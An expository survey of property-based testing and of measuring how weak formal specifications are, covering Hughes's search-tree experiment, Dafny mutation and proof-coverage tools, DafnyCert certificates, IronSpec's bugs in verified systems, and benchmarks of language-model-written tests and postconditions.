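An older page of the Hypothesis documentation, *Details and advanced features*, warns that discarding inputs risks "accidentally testing a lot less than you think you are". Hypothesis now gives a warning when a test discards too many inputs, but a filter can discard very few and still remove exactly those that would reveal a bug. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe a test of the PostgreSQL database that compares two functions that should agree about the same rows. The test discards every query the server rejects, so it can't detect a server that wrongly rejects a valid query.

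Some bugs appear only when two generated values happen to be equal. Hughes illustrates this with the false property that two integers x and y always differ. A tool that chose both uniformly from all 64-bit integers would almost never find a counterexample. QuickCheck generates small integers more often, so the two are equal in about 3.3% of tests. Hughes wrote a generator that chooses from a smaller set, which raises this to 9.3%.

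### Eight bugs in a search tree

Hughes compared several kinds of property on a binary search tree, a data structure that stores values under keys. Every key in a node's left branch must be smaller than the node's own key, and every key in its right branch must be larger. The program can insert an entry, delete one, look up a key, and form the union of two trees. Hughes made eight faulty versions and first tested whether each operation returned a tree with its keys in the required order.

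| Bug | Do validity properties find it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Insert discards the existing tree | no |
| 2. Insert adds a duplicate if the key already exists | yes |
| 3. Insert keeps the old value if the key already exists | no |
| 4. Delete also removes everything above the deleted key | no |
| 5. Delete goes the wrong way when comparing keys | no |
| 6. Union assumes that all keys in the first tree come first | yes |
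| 7. Union wrongly infers the order of the keys from the two roots | yes |
| 8. Union sometimes keeps the wrong value for a shared key | no |

The validity properties miss five buggy versions because those versions return valid trees with the wrong contents. A program in which every operation returns an empty tree would also pass these properties.

The other main kinds of property found all eight bugs between them, and each kind found all eight on its own. For insertion, they look like this:

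- **Postcondition:** after inserting a value under a key, looking up that key returns the new value, and looking up any other key returns what it did before.
- **Metamorphic property**, which relates the results of two calls: inserting two entries in either order gives the same contents, except that the last insertion wins if the keys are equal.
- **Model-based property:** converting the tree to a sorted list after the insertion gives the same list as converting it first and then inserting the entry into the list.

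Hughes also measured how many tests a property needed, on average, to expose a bug it could detect. He left out bug 2 because it disrupts the generator.

| Kind of property | Mean | Fastest case | Slowest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 5.8 | 3.1 | 9.8 |
| Metamorphic | 56 | 2.4 | 714 |
| Postcondition | 77 | 7.1 | 245 |

A property that needs 714 tests on average to find its bug would miss it in about 87% of 100-test runs. Two logically equivalent properties can differ greatly in how quickly they find a bug. For the same bug in the union operation, the postcondition needed 50 tests and the model-based property needed 8.4. The postcondition looks up one random key in the result, while the model-based property compares all the keys and values. This difference wouldn't matter in a proof, which covers every key.

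Small gaps in a property make it miss bugs. A postcondition for insertion that looked up only the inserted key would accept bug 1, which keeps the new entry but loses the rest of the tree. A weaker version of the metamorphic property uses a precondition to exclude equal keys. This makes the property simpler, but it misses bug 3, which occurs only when a key is already in the tree.

The generator needs testing too, especially if it uses the code under test. Hughes's generator builds trees by calling the insert function. With bug 2 it produces invalid trees, so tests of delete fail even though delete is correct. With bug 1 it can't produce a tree with more than one entry, so delete and union are barely tested. Hughes therefore adds a property that every generated tree is valid. This property exposes bug 2 but not bug 1, because one-entry trees are valid. Measuring the generated inputs also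 helps. In one measurement, a randomly chosen key was missing from the tree in almost 80% of tests, so most tests of insertion checked that an unrelated key hadn't appeared.

Model-based properties performed best here, but a sorted list is an unusually convenient model, and Haskell already has most of the functions for it. Hughes notes that a model of a complicated system can take a lot of work to write, or can be so similar to the program that both have the same bugs. The experiment was also small, and one person both planted the bugs and wrote the properties.

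### Properties written by language models

Choosing properties and writing generators takes skill, which has discouraged many programmers from using property-based testing. Vikram and colleagues tested whether language models could do both from documentation alone, for 40 Python library functions. With GPT-4, the best of three models, 42% of the tests ran without errors and passed on the real library, which the researchers assumed to be correct. Some of the failing tests were too strong. One assumed that a graph without cycles has fewer connections than nodes, which is true of undirected graphs but not of directed ones.

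To see whether the usable tests could detect wrong outputs, the researchers changed each function's output to violate one documented property at a time. The tests caught between 44% and 80% of the changed versions, depending on the model and prompt. But many properties had no usable test, so GPT-4's tests covered only 20.5% of the 200. GPT-4 had also extracted those properties from the documentation, sometimes incorrectly. For example, it listed the property that running totals never decrease, which is false for lists with negative numbers.

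Agents can do better because they run their tests and revise them. Maaz and colleagues had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 test 100 Python packages for about $5,500. It produced 984 bug reports. The researchers reviewed 50 from the 80% that the model had rated highest, and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting. One was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

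The reviewers often disagreed at first about what counted as a bug, and the agent also had trouble judging this. For example, it reported that a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The developers replied that this was intended, because the function can give dates in a different calendar.

Reviewing an agent's reports can't reveal the bugs it missed, so Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PBT-Bench*, planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and asked agents to find them with property tests based on the documentation. The libraries' own tests still passed with the bugs in place, and ordinary random inputs almost never triggered them. The share found ranged from 42.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast to 83.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2%, but this fell to 39.3% when the prompt asked only for a test that fails, without mentioning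 property-based testing, because it usually stopped after the first bug.

The generator was the most common cause of the failures that Jing and colleagues examined. In 31% of cases the agent had used `assume` to discard the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and in another 31% the generator's range of values didn't include them. The benchmark consists of bugs that need unusual inputs, so it is bound to expose narrow generators more than everyday code would, and these results don't show that models rarely write weak properties.

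Naziri and colleagues ran Maaz and colleagues' agent on harder targets, including databases, compilers and system software, with a newer model, Claude Opus 5. After checking the results, they reported 180 bugs. So far, developers have confirmed 65 as new and rejected three. Another 44 were real bugs that others had already reported. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The rest were wrong results, which a test can detect only if its property is strong enough.

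One of these bugs was in cronie, a program that runs jobs on a schedule. The agent read the manual, wrote a 92-line model of the schedule format, and compared the model's times with cronie's. For a job that should run every second day from Sunday, cronie also listed a Monday. The comparison exposed the bug because the model was based on the manual instead of cronie's code. In the study, 78% of the properties came from documentation and 14% from code, according to labels that another language model assigned.

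Without the checking, the results were much less reliable. In a separate random sample of 30 failures from the agent's tests, only nine were real bugs. False alarms waste developers' time, so the agent is instructed to revise tests that raise them, and to leave out valid inputs rather than risk generating invalid ones. But this can exclude inputs that reveal real bugs. While testing PyTorch's `ifftshift` function, the agent reported a failure that occurs when there are no dimensions to rearrange. The final saved test no longer generates such calls, so anyone who runs only that test will miss the bug. Naziri and colleagues recommend that these tools record which inputs they exclude.

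## Measuring how much a specification leaves open

For the list [3, 1, 2, 3], one can count the outputs that each sorting postcondition accepts. Such a count is impossible for most specifications, because a method may have infinitely many inputs and each input may have infinitely many acceptable outputs. Researchers instead measure indirectly by looking for a second program that satisfies the specification, examining which lines a proof depended on, or trying to prove that each input has only one acceptable output. They can do this with only the program and its specification, but they also need examples or a person's judgement to compare the specification with the task.

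### Changing the program

Mutation testing is an old way of judging a set of tests. A tool makes many altered copies of a program, called mutants, and counts how many of them fail a test. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) applied the idea to specifications by replacing the tests with the Dafny verifier. A mutant is "killed" if it no longer verifies against the specification and survives if it still does.

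mutation score = killed / (killed + survived)

One program in their collection should return every element that two arrays have in common. Its postcondition requires each returned element to be in both arrays but doesn't require each shared element to be returned. A mutant without the `if` block that adds elements to the result always returns an empty list, and it survives. Changing the postcondition's `==>` to `<==>` kills it.

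MutDafny makes 40 kinds of change. The researchers adapted 30 from tools for other languages, such as replacing `+` with `-` or deleting a statement. They derived the other ten from past corrections to Dafny projects. One of these uses the wrong field of a record, so that price × stock becomes price × price. From 794 programs, the tool produced 118,458 mutants:

| Outcome | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
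| Killed | 76,517 | 64.6% |
| Survived | 30,459 | 25.7% |
| Not a valid program | 10,996 | 9.3% |
| Timed out | 486 | 0.4% |

The score leaves out the last two rows. It averaged 82% per program.

A surviving mutant doesn't always reveal a gap in the specification. Suppose `find_max` goes through a list and sets `best` to `x` whenever `x > best`. A mutant that uses `x >= best` returns the same number for every list, so no correct postcondition could kill it. Programmers call such a mutant *equivalent*, and no algorithm can recognise every equivalent mutant.

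Someone therefore has to read the surviving mutants. Amaral and colleagues chose 24 files at random and spent eight hours on 284 survivors in methods with postconditions. They judged 157 to be equivalent and couldn't decide about 50. The other 77 exposed only five weak specifications, because one gap can let many mutants through. Three of the five had the same missing direction as the array example. Another bounded a sum of common divisors only from below. The last, for insertion into a search tree, required the result to be a valid tree but not to contain the new value.

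A killed mutant also doesn't prove that the postcondition ruled it out. Dafny needs loop invariants to verify a loop, and the author wrote them for the original program. A mutant that breaks an invariant fails to verify, even if its outputs satisfy the postcondition. The score also depends on which changes the tool tries. A specification that rejects every small change to a program may still accept a completely different program.

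### What the proof used

Mutation testing requires a new verification for every mutant. Tomb and Joshi instead get information about every line from a single proof, by recording which facts the proof used. This record can reveal contradictory or unnecessary assumptions, and the same method applies to code. They call a statement *covered* if some change to it could make verification fail.

To compute coverage, the tool labels each statement, and the solver then lists the labels it used in its proof. Logicians call this list an unsatisfiable core. A statement whose label appears in no core is uncovered, which means that either the specification doesn't constrain it or the program can never reach it.

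When Dafny's binary search has no postcondition, the line that computes the midpoint is covered, because a different midpoint could lie outside the array. The two `return` statements are uncovered, because the method could return 12 for every search and still verify. In this case, the uncovered lines are exactly the ones that a postcondition should constrain.

On four code collections, the analysis raised the mean time per query by 20% to 73%. The median changed by only −4% to 6%, so a few difficult proofs caused most of the extra time.

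Solvers sometimes list statements that the proof didn't need, which makes uncovered code look covered. *ProofPulse* (Silva, Martins and Mendes, 2026) reduces this error by removing unnecessary entries from the list. The tool also distinguishes statements that helped to prove a postcondition from those that served only other checks, such as whether an index is in range. However, it always reports conditions that begin with "for all" as uncovered, even when the proof needs them.

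The more serious problem is that a proof can use every line of a program even when the postcondition is weak. For example, a function that computes the volume of a cylinder might have the postcondition that the volume isn't negative. The proof uses the formula to show this, and changing that line to return −1 would break the proof, so the line is covered. But a program that always returns 0 also satisfies the postcondition. Coverage requires only that *some* change would break the proof, while a strong postcondition has to rule out every change that gives a wrong result.

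The researchers compared ProofPulse's flags with human labels for postconditions in a collection of model-written Dafny programs. With the shortened lists, ProofPulse flagged 13 of the 34 weak postconditions and none of the 184 strong ones. A flag was reliable, but the absence of one was weak evidence that a postcondition was strong, since 90% of unflagged postconditions were strong, compared with 84% of all postconditions.

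### Proving that only one output is allowed

A verifier can also check directly whether a specification leaves any choice. *VeriEquivBench* illustrates this with a method `Max`, which returns the larger of two integers but has the weak postcondition `max >= a`:

```
method Check_Max_Spec(a: int, b: int) returns (max: int) {
  max := *;                  // choose any integer
  assume max >= a;           // that meets the postcondition
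  var value := Max(a, b);
  assert value == max;
}
```

For a = 3 and b = 5, the postcondition allows every integer from 3 up. Dafny can't prove the assertion, because the chosen number and the returned number may differ. If the postcondition also required the result to be at least b and equal to one of the inputs, both numbers would have to be 5.

*VeriEquivBench* describes this as a test of whether the specification implies the code. However, when one method calls another, Dafny uses only the called method's contract, not its body. The check therefore establishes that any two results the contract allows are equal, whatever the code does.

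Silva and colleagues define this formally in *DafnyCert*. Let X_P be the set of inputs that meet the precondition, and let A(x) be the set of outputs that the postcondition allows for input x.

| DafnyCert's term | Definition |
|---|---|
| Strong | X_P isn't empty, and A(x) has exactly one member for every x in X_P |
| Weak | A(x) has more than one member for some x in X_P |
| Vacuous | X_P is empty |
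| Infeasible | A(x) is empty for some x in X_P |

"Weak" here means underdetermined. A weak specification is not necessarily too weak, because its author may have intended to leave the choice open. The bank transfer contract is infeasible because it covers transfers from an account to itself.

To prove that a specification is strong, DafnyCert builds a small program around the method, called a harness. The harness calls the method M twice with the same input:

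```
method check(x1: X, x2: X) returns (y1: Y, y2: Y)
  requires P(x1) && P(x2) && x1 == x2
  ensures y1 == y2
{
  y1 := M(x1);
  y2 := M(x2);
}
```

DafnyCert assumes that M is deterministic, so both calls return the same result when the program runs. Dafny can't use that fact in the proof. It can rely only on each result satisfying the postcondition, so the harness verifies only if A(x) has at most one member for every valid x. Verifying M itself shows that A(x) has at least one member, since M always finishes with an acceptable output. An `assert false` test checks for a contradictory precondition, though it can miss some contradictions.

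*VeriEquivBench*'s version needs only one call, but it fails for some strong specifications. For a method that squares every entry of an array, the harness starts with an arbitrary array as the possible result. Dafny can't prove that this array existed before the call, so after the call it can no longer prove what the array contains. With two real calls, Dafny can use the usual facts about returned arrays for both results.

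Even the two-call harness can fail for a strong specification, so a failure is no evidence of weakness. For example, the method `addPairwise` returns the sums of neighbouring entries in a list. Its postcondition fixes the length of the result and every entry, but Dafny needs a few extra lines of proof to establish that two lists with equal entries are equal.

### A second program and an input

When the harness fails, DafnyCert looks for evidence that the specification is underdetermined. This evidence is a certificate, a file containing a second program and an input. Dafny must verify both the original program and the second one against the same contract. The input must meet the precondition, and the two programs must return different results for it. Both results then satisfy the postcondition, so the specification allows at least two outputs for that input.

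One certificate concerns `AddMinimumRungs`, a method from *VeriEquivBench*. A climber starts on the floor and can't take a step larger than `dist`. The method receives the heights of a ladder's rungs and should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that the climber can reach the top. The precondition requires at least one rung, positive heights in increasing order, and a positive `dist`. The postcondition is only this:

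```
ensures result >= 0
```

The second program's body is a single line, `result := 0`, and it verifies. The input is a ladder with one rung at height 463, and `dist` is 1.

| Program | Result | Verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (463 − 1) / 1 = 462 | yes |
| `result := 0` | 0 | yes |

The task has only one right answer for each ladder, so this specification, which *VeriEquivBench* had labelled strong, is too weak as well as underdetermined.

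DafnyCert finds such certificates in three steps:

1. It generates up to 200 valid inputs and records the original program's results.
2. It uses MutDafny, with some added kinds of change, to make mutants, and keeps those that verify.
3. It runs each surviving mutant on the recorded inputs until one gives a different result.

The third step filters out the equivalent mutants that took Amaral and colleagues so long to read, since an equivalent mutant never gives a different result. The tool may also miss a useful mutant if none of the inputs it tries reveals the difference.

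Generating random inputs and discarding the invalid ones would leave few inputs for testing `AddMinimumRungs`, a problem that also occurs in property-based testing. DafnyCert therefore recognises common preconditions and builds inputs that satisfy them directly. This raised the share of methods with at least one valid input from 87.8% to 96.4%.

The most productive change replaces a method's whole body with default values, such as 0 or an empty list. In a sample with 431 underdetermined specifications from *VeriEquivBench*, this change alone was enough to show that 69% of them were underdetermined, although it produced only 0.6% of the mutants. Most of these specifications therefore accept a trivial implementation.

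### Certificates for 3,910 methods

Silva and colleagues applied DafnyCert to methods from *VeriEquivBench* and from Dafny-Synthesis, an older collection of simple tasks that GPT-4 and PaLM-2 had solved in Dafny.

| Collection | Methods | One output per input | Underdetermined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench | 3,692 | 420 | 3,272 |
| Dafny-Synthesis | 218 | 167 | 51 |
| Total | 3,910 | 587 | 3,323 |

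The figure of 3,323, or 85%, isn't an estimate for verified code in general. *VeriEquivBench* contains many specifications that its makers knew were incomplete, because the fuller versions had failed to verify. The share in Dafny-Synthesis is 23%. Both collections consist of short, self-contained problems, and the researchers excluded 2,612 methods that Dafny couldn't verify.

DafnyCert produced certificates for 3,570 methods (91.3%) automatically. The researchers completed four of the remaining 340 by hand and gave the other 336 to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5, which finished them for about $90. A separate program, the validator, checks that the original method and contract are unchanged, rejects unproved assumptions, and runs Dafny again. Anyone who relies on a certificate therefore has to trust only the validator and Dafny, not DafnyCert or the agent. They also have to assume that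 a strong specification's precondition isn't contradictory.

Of the 268 underdetermined specifications that DafnyCert couldn't certify, 107 had preconditions for which it found no valid input. For another 145, it found valid inputs but no mutant that gave a different result. The 72 strong ones needed longer proofs, with a median of 32 added lines, and most of those proofs used induction. More computing time would probably not have helped, since Dafny typically stopped without a proof on these harnesses within seconds.

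With certificates for every method, the researchers could compare the cheaper measures. The table shows how many specifications each tool classified correctly.

| Tool | Underdetermined (of 3,323) | One output (of 587) | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriEquivBench's check | 3,087 | 453 | 2.1 hours |
| ProofPulse | 2,873 | 412 | 4.2 hours |
| DafnyCert | 3,286 | 526 | 58.0 hours |

The middle column makes *VeriEquivBench*'s check look better than it is, because the check counts every specification it can't prove strong as weak. A tool that called every specification weak would get all 3,323 weak ones right and all 587 strong ones wrong. ProofPulse classified 393 underdetermined specifications as strong, which is the error the cylinder example illustrates.

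DafnyCert had no certificate for 324 of the methods in its row, so it used the mutation score instead and treated anything below 100% as weak. Equivalent mutants kept 61 of the 72 strong specifications in this group below 100%, while 21 underdetermined ones scored 100%. These methods are the hardest cases, so the score would do better on ordinary ones, but it still doesn't prove that a specification is strong or weak.

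### Freedom and intent

The certificates conflict with the collections' own labels for 638 of the 3,910 methods (16.3%). Some of this conflict is an artefact, because *VeriEquivBench* gives one label to a whole file, which may contain several methods. Among files with only one method, 252 of the 359 specifications labelled strong (70.2%) were underdetermined.

In the other direction, 88 of the 1,175 specifications labelled weak allow only one output. The researchers read ten of these, and all ten matched their task descriptions. The labels were wrong because they recorded how each specification was produced. A model first translated the task into a specification labelled "strong", which didn't have to verify, and then wrote a verified program with a specification labelled "weak". In five of the ten cases, the "strong" specification had no postcondition.

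In Dafny-Synthesis, where people had assigned the labels, the certificates contradicted only 20 of 218. In 19 of those cases, annotators had called an underdetermined specification strong. In the other case, they had called a specification weak even though it allowed exactly one output for each input. Both the label and the certificate were right, because that one output wasn't what the task asked for.

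The annotators and DafnyCert had answered different questions. A certificate shows how many outputs the text allows, and the annotators judged whether the text fits the task. All four combinations occur:

| | Allows one output | Allows several outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the task | sorting numbers: in order and a rearrangement | route planning: any shortest route |
| Doesn't fit | leap years: divisible by 4 | ladder: result ≥ 0 |

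A certificate can identify the column but not the row. The leap-year specification would pass the two-call harness immediately, even though it gives the wrong answer for 1900.

A certificate of strength covers only inputs that meet the precondition, so it also doesn't account for the freedom a specification leaves on inputs the precondition excludes. If the precondition of `find_max` required a list with exactly one element, the specification would count as strong even though it allows any output for longer lists.

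A trusted reference program provides some of the missing evidence. If the program satisfies a specification that allows only one output for each valid input, that output must be the one the program produces. Each test of the program is therefore also a test of the specification. But if the program is wrong, the specification is wrong in the same way, so evidence that either one fits the task has to come from outside both.

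### Testing a specification with examples

The simplest outside evidence is an example with a known answer. Agarwal and colleagues sort such examples into four groups. For the task of finding the leftmost position of k in a sorted list, they look like this:

| Group | Example | The specification should | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid input | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | accept it | the precondition is too narrow |
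| Invalid input | [3, 2, 3], k = 2 | reject it | the precondition is too broad |
| Right output | −1 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 24 | accept it | the postcondition rejects correct programs |
| Wrong output | 3 for [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], k = 20 | reject it | the postcondition accepts wrong programs |

A specification that is too weak rejects a valid input or accepts a wrong output. Ordinary test suites contain many valid inputs with their right outputs but few wrong outputs, so they can easily miss a weak postcondition.

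Agarwal and colleagues obtained the other examples from Codeforces, a programming contest website where competitors try to break one another's programs with difficult inputs. They counted an input as invalid if the site rejected it. If the site accepted it, they counted the attacked program's output as right or wrong according to the site's verdict. On average, each problem has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs. The wrong outputs are especially useful because they come from programs that people believed were correct.

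Specifications are logical formulas that may not run as code, so it isn't always obvious whether one accepts an example. The evaluator first uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification gives the expected answer. If that fails, the evaluator translates the formula into ordinary Rust code and runs it. For instance, a condition on every position in a list becomes a loop. The translation is not proven exact, and it works only if each "for all" or "there exists" covers a limited range.

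One model appeared to solve 77% of the tasks when its specifications were tested only on valid inputs and right outputs, but adding invalid inputs and wrong outputs lowered its score to 58%. Asking a language model to judge the specifications was less reliable than running the examples. GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of the 191 specifications of its own that compiled but failed at least one example.

Other researchers create their own wrong outputs. As Silva and colleagues describe it, Lahiri's method alters the correct outputs in an existing test suite and counts how many of the altered ones the specification rejects. This works well if each input has one right answer. If an input has several, an altered output may also be right, and a good specification would score lower for accepting it.

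Passing all four groups is good evidence that the specification fits the task, but examples cover only the inputs that somebody tried. A proof that the specification allows only one output for each valid input complements the examples by covering all such inputs, but it doesn't show that the output is right.

### Ten bugs in verified systems

These methods have also found faults in larger verified systems. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) combined three ways of testing specifications and found ten bugs in six such systems. The developers confirmed all ten.

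The method that needs the least computation is a sanity check that reads the contract without running a verifier. It gives its most serious warning if no postcondition mentions the input, or if none mentions the output. The sorting postcondition "the result is in order" triggers this warning because it never refers to the original list, and "result ≥ 0" for the ladder would trigger it for the same reason. The check gives a milder warning if the postconditions constrain only part of the output.

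IronSpec's second method mutates the specification instead of the program. Suppose a postcondition requires an account balance to be at least 0. The tool changes "at least" to "more than" and runs the proof again. If the proof still succeeds, the program never leaves an account empty, although the specification allows it to. The author must then decide whether an empty account is acceptable.

This approach avoids some of the trouble with equivalent mutants. A verifier can often prove that a changed specification is equivalent to the original or weaker. The program must already satisfy such a specification, so the tool discards it. Comparing two programs this way is much harder. Of the 61 changed specifications that remained, Goldweber and colleagues considered 13 false alarms. However, the method needs an existing program and proof, and it can miss a bug that the program and its specification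 share.

In the third method, a person writes small proofs about chosen examples. For instance, they try to prove that a sorting specification rejects [42, 500] as the result for [42, 1, 500]. If that fails, they try to prove that the specification accepts it. If the second proof succeeds, it confirms the bug. If both fail, the verifier needs more help. The researchers tried this on ten deliberately faulty sorting specifications. A set of 21 proofs exposed all ten, but using only wrong outputs or only right outputs as examples would have missed some.

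| System | Bugs | First clue | Example of what the specification allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrueSat, a solver for logical formulas | 2 | sanity check | ignoring the input when constructing a formula |
| Ethereum 2.0 specification | 1 | sanity check | arbitrary values in part of the output |
| Amazon's encryption library | 2 | sanity check | a single zero byte as the encrypted text |
| Distributed Validator, for Ethereum | 1 | changed specification | messages from an attacker that break the system's safety rule |
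| daisy-nfsd, a file server | 1 | changed specification | returning an error for every request |
| QBFT, a blockchain protocol | 3 | proofs about examples | forged signatures |

Tools supplied the first clue for seven of the ten bugs, but in every case a person had to decide whether the behaviour was intended. In the encryption library, for example, the code appeared correct, and only the contract would have accepted the zero byte. The daisy-nfsd bug took one to two hours to find and understand, most of it spent learning how the system worked.

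The QBFT bugs had hidden one another. QBFT lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest, so its specification includes a model of what an attacker can do. An attacker should be able to copy signatures from any message it receives, but the model allowed this only for some kinds of message. That restriction made the safety proof easier, much as a strong precondition does.

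When the researchers removed the restriction, the safety proof failed, and they found a case in which the system was unsafe under the model. A second bug caused this by letting the attacker use honest computers' signatures without having received them. A third, related bug let even an honest computer propose a block that already carried a full set of signatures. While the first bug was in place, the proof had succeeded despite the other two.

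## Specifications written by language models

People wrote the specifications in which IronSpec found its ten bugs. Language models now also write specifications, and their postconditions can likewise be too strong or too weak. Running a correct program will reveal a postcondition that is too strong, but one that is too weak goes unnoticed unless someone also tries wrong programs.

In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024) introduced the two-part measure that later studies use. They checked whether a model's postcondition held on the correct program, and then whether it rejected faulty versions. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and StarChat on short Python functions. Prasetya and colleagues report that the models produced no correct postcondition for about 39% of the functions, possibly because each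 postcondition had to fit into a single assertion.

Conditions can hold on the correct program and still fail to reject wrong ones. In *Beyond Code Generation* (2024), He, Zhai and Pan give four checks for a function that multiplies two numbers. The result must be a number, it must not be missing, it must be 0 if either input is 0, and it must equal the product. A function that returns twice the product passes the first three. Prasetya and colleagues found that small models with about 7 billion parameters wrote conditions that held on the correct program 99% of the time, but many such conditions are like the first three checks.

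### Postconditions for real code

*POSTCONDBENCH* applies both parts of the measure to 420 methods from 121 open-source projects, half in Python and half in Java. The models wrote postconditions for icontract or JML. A postcondition counts as true here if the original method never violates it during the project's tests, and as strong if it also rejects every mutant of the method. Each method has about 24 mutants on average. Every mutant fails at least one of the project's tests, so none is equivalent to the original.

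| Model | True | True and strong | Strong, as a share of the true ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 33% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% | 44% |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.8% | 5.5% | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.0% | 4.4% | 40% |

Claude wrote true postconditions most often, but two thirds of them accepted at least one faulty version of the program. GPT-5 wrote fewer true postconditions but more strong ones, so ranking the two models by truth alone would put Claude first, even though GPT-5 is better for catching bugs.

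Scores stayed low even when postconditions no longer had to catch all 24 mutants. When the researchers kept only a random tenth of the mutants, or two or three per method, Claude's score rose only to 29.8% and GPT-5's to 33.1%. More than half of Claude's true postconditions therefore missed at least one of these few mutants. The choice of methods favours the models, because the researchers dropped 111 of the 531 methods they had sampled, about half because the notation couldn't express what was needed and the rest because a strong postcondition was hard even for experts to write.

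In a hand-checked sample of misses, 78% came from the loose conditions on returned values described earlier. Another 16% came from state that the postcondition left unconstrained. In one case, the postcondition checked an object's other fields but not `_points`, so it passed a mutant that set `_points` incorrectly. In the remaining 6%, the postcondition crashed on the mutant's output instead of rejecting it.

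Language models do much worse on longer methods. Given only the code, Claude wrote a strong postcondition for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines, but only 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more. Methods that depend on other parts of their project were also harder than self-contained ones.

Just over half of the false postconditions in a sample from GPT-5 and Claude misused the notation, for example by applying JML's `\old` to a variable that didn't exist before the call. About a third were too strong, because they required behaviour that nobody had asked for. For example, the documentation of one Python function says that it removes repeated and trailing underscores from a name, but Claude's postcondition also ruled out leading underscores.

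### Specifications from a problem statement

The Codeforces problems of Agarwal and colleagues are a harder test, because the model must also write the precondition and has no program to look at. Each model worked as an agent that could run the verifier on three sample cases, with a budget of $2.50 and 75 minutes per problem. The first column of figures counts the specifications that accepted every valid input and every correct output. The second counts those that also rejected every invalid input and every wrong output.

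| Model | Accepts what it should | Also rejects what it should | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% | 4.6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% | 18.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% | 7.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% | 7.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% | 3.3 |

The last column is a rough count of weak specifications, because it includes preconditions that admit invalid inputs, which make a contract too strong, and leaves out specifications that fail in both directions. Still, weakness is clearly a bigger problem for GPT-5.3 Codex than for Gemini. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote both of the weak postconditions described earlier, the one that accepts 3 and 6 as a pair without a common divisor and the one that accepts any rectangle instead of the best. Kimi's postcondition for the rectangle task was even weaker. It required only two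 pairs of equal numbers, so it accepted a rectangle with four sides of length −1. The three open models at the bottom failed mostly because many of their specifications didn't compile.

One of Gemini's postconditions had the opposite fault and rejected a correct answer. The problem asks how many points with whole-number coordinates lie inside a set of circles. Gemini's postcondition computed the answer by building horizontal intervals, sorting them and merging the overlaps. For a circle of radius 2 centred at 0 and a circle of radius 1 centred at 1, it got the count wrong and rejected the correct answer, 13. Claude Opus 4.6's postcondition used a simpler method, counting the points column by column, and passed every test.

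These models can often solve the problems whose specifications they get wrong. GPT-5.3 Codex wrote faulty specifications for 187 problems in which each input has one right answer, yet it solved 153 of them in Python. It was also inconsistent across three separate runs. It succeeded on about 57% of the problems in each run, but on 75.6% at least once and on only 34.8% all three times. Many of its failures therefore look more like slips than limits of ability.

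Prasetya and colleagues suggest why a model that can write a program may still fail to specify it. A description such as "returns an increasingly sorted copy" tells a programmer what to compute, but someone writing a postcondition has to turn it into a test of somebody else's answer. None of the 24 models in their study got all 40 tasks right, and the models did better on preconditions than on postconditions.

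VERINA, a benchmark in Lean, also scores the two kinds of fault separately, but it compares each specification with a reference written by experts. Some of those references are faulty, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the model's specification is wrong. Agarwal and colleagues' examples avoid that problem.

### Specifications that a verifier has accepted

A verifier filters out false specifications but not weak ones, and an empty specification passes more easily than any other. *Spec-Harness* collected 14,936 JML specifications that OpenJML had accepted for existing Java methods. About 5% came from Houdini and Daikon, two older tools that don't use language models. The rest came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three open models with 32 to 34 billion parameters.

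Of these accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. More than half of those had no specification at all, because the model had returned the original method. With one set of prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder 32B appeared to succeed on 255 methods without annotating any of them. In another 5.6% of cases, the model had changed the code, so the verifier checked a different program.

The researchers then tested each specification against known correct outputs and slightly altered versions of them. Only 35.6% of the specifications accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the altered ones. This figure is approximate, because the automatic verdict agreed with two human raters on 67 of the 100 specifications they judged. Most of the disagreements concerned preconditions that exclude valid inputs.

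Newer models do better. SpecGen, one of the prompting techniques, reached the three-quarters standard on 44% of the methods in an easier collection and 11% in a harder one, using the model whose specifications verified most often on each. An agent running gpt-6.1-sol, with only the verifier for feedback, reached 60% and 25%. Part of the gain probably comes from working as an agent, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 44% to 52% on the easier collection when it ran inside Claude Code. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

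### Specifications for faulty code

In all the experiments so far that showed models a program, the program was correct, but people usually verify a program because they don't know whether it is. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore used 500 correct and 903 faulty C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. Each model saw the problem statement and one program, without being told whether the program was correct. It then wrote a specification, and Frama-C tried to prove that the program met it. If the specification is faithful, this proof should fail for every faulty program.

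| Model (reasoning turned off) | Correct programs verified | Faulty programs verified | Specification follows the fault | Specification merely too weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 126 (25.2%) | 33 (3.7%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (15.6%) | 69 (7.6%) | 36 | 33 |
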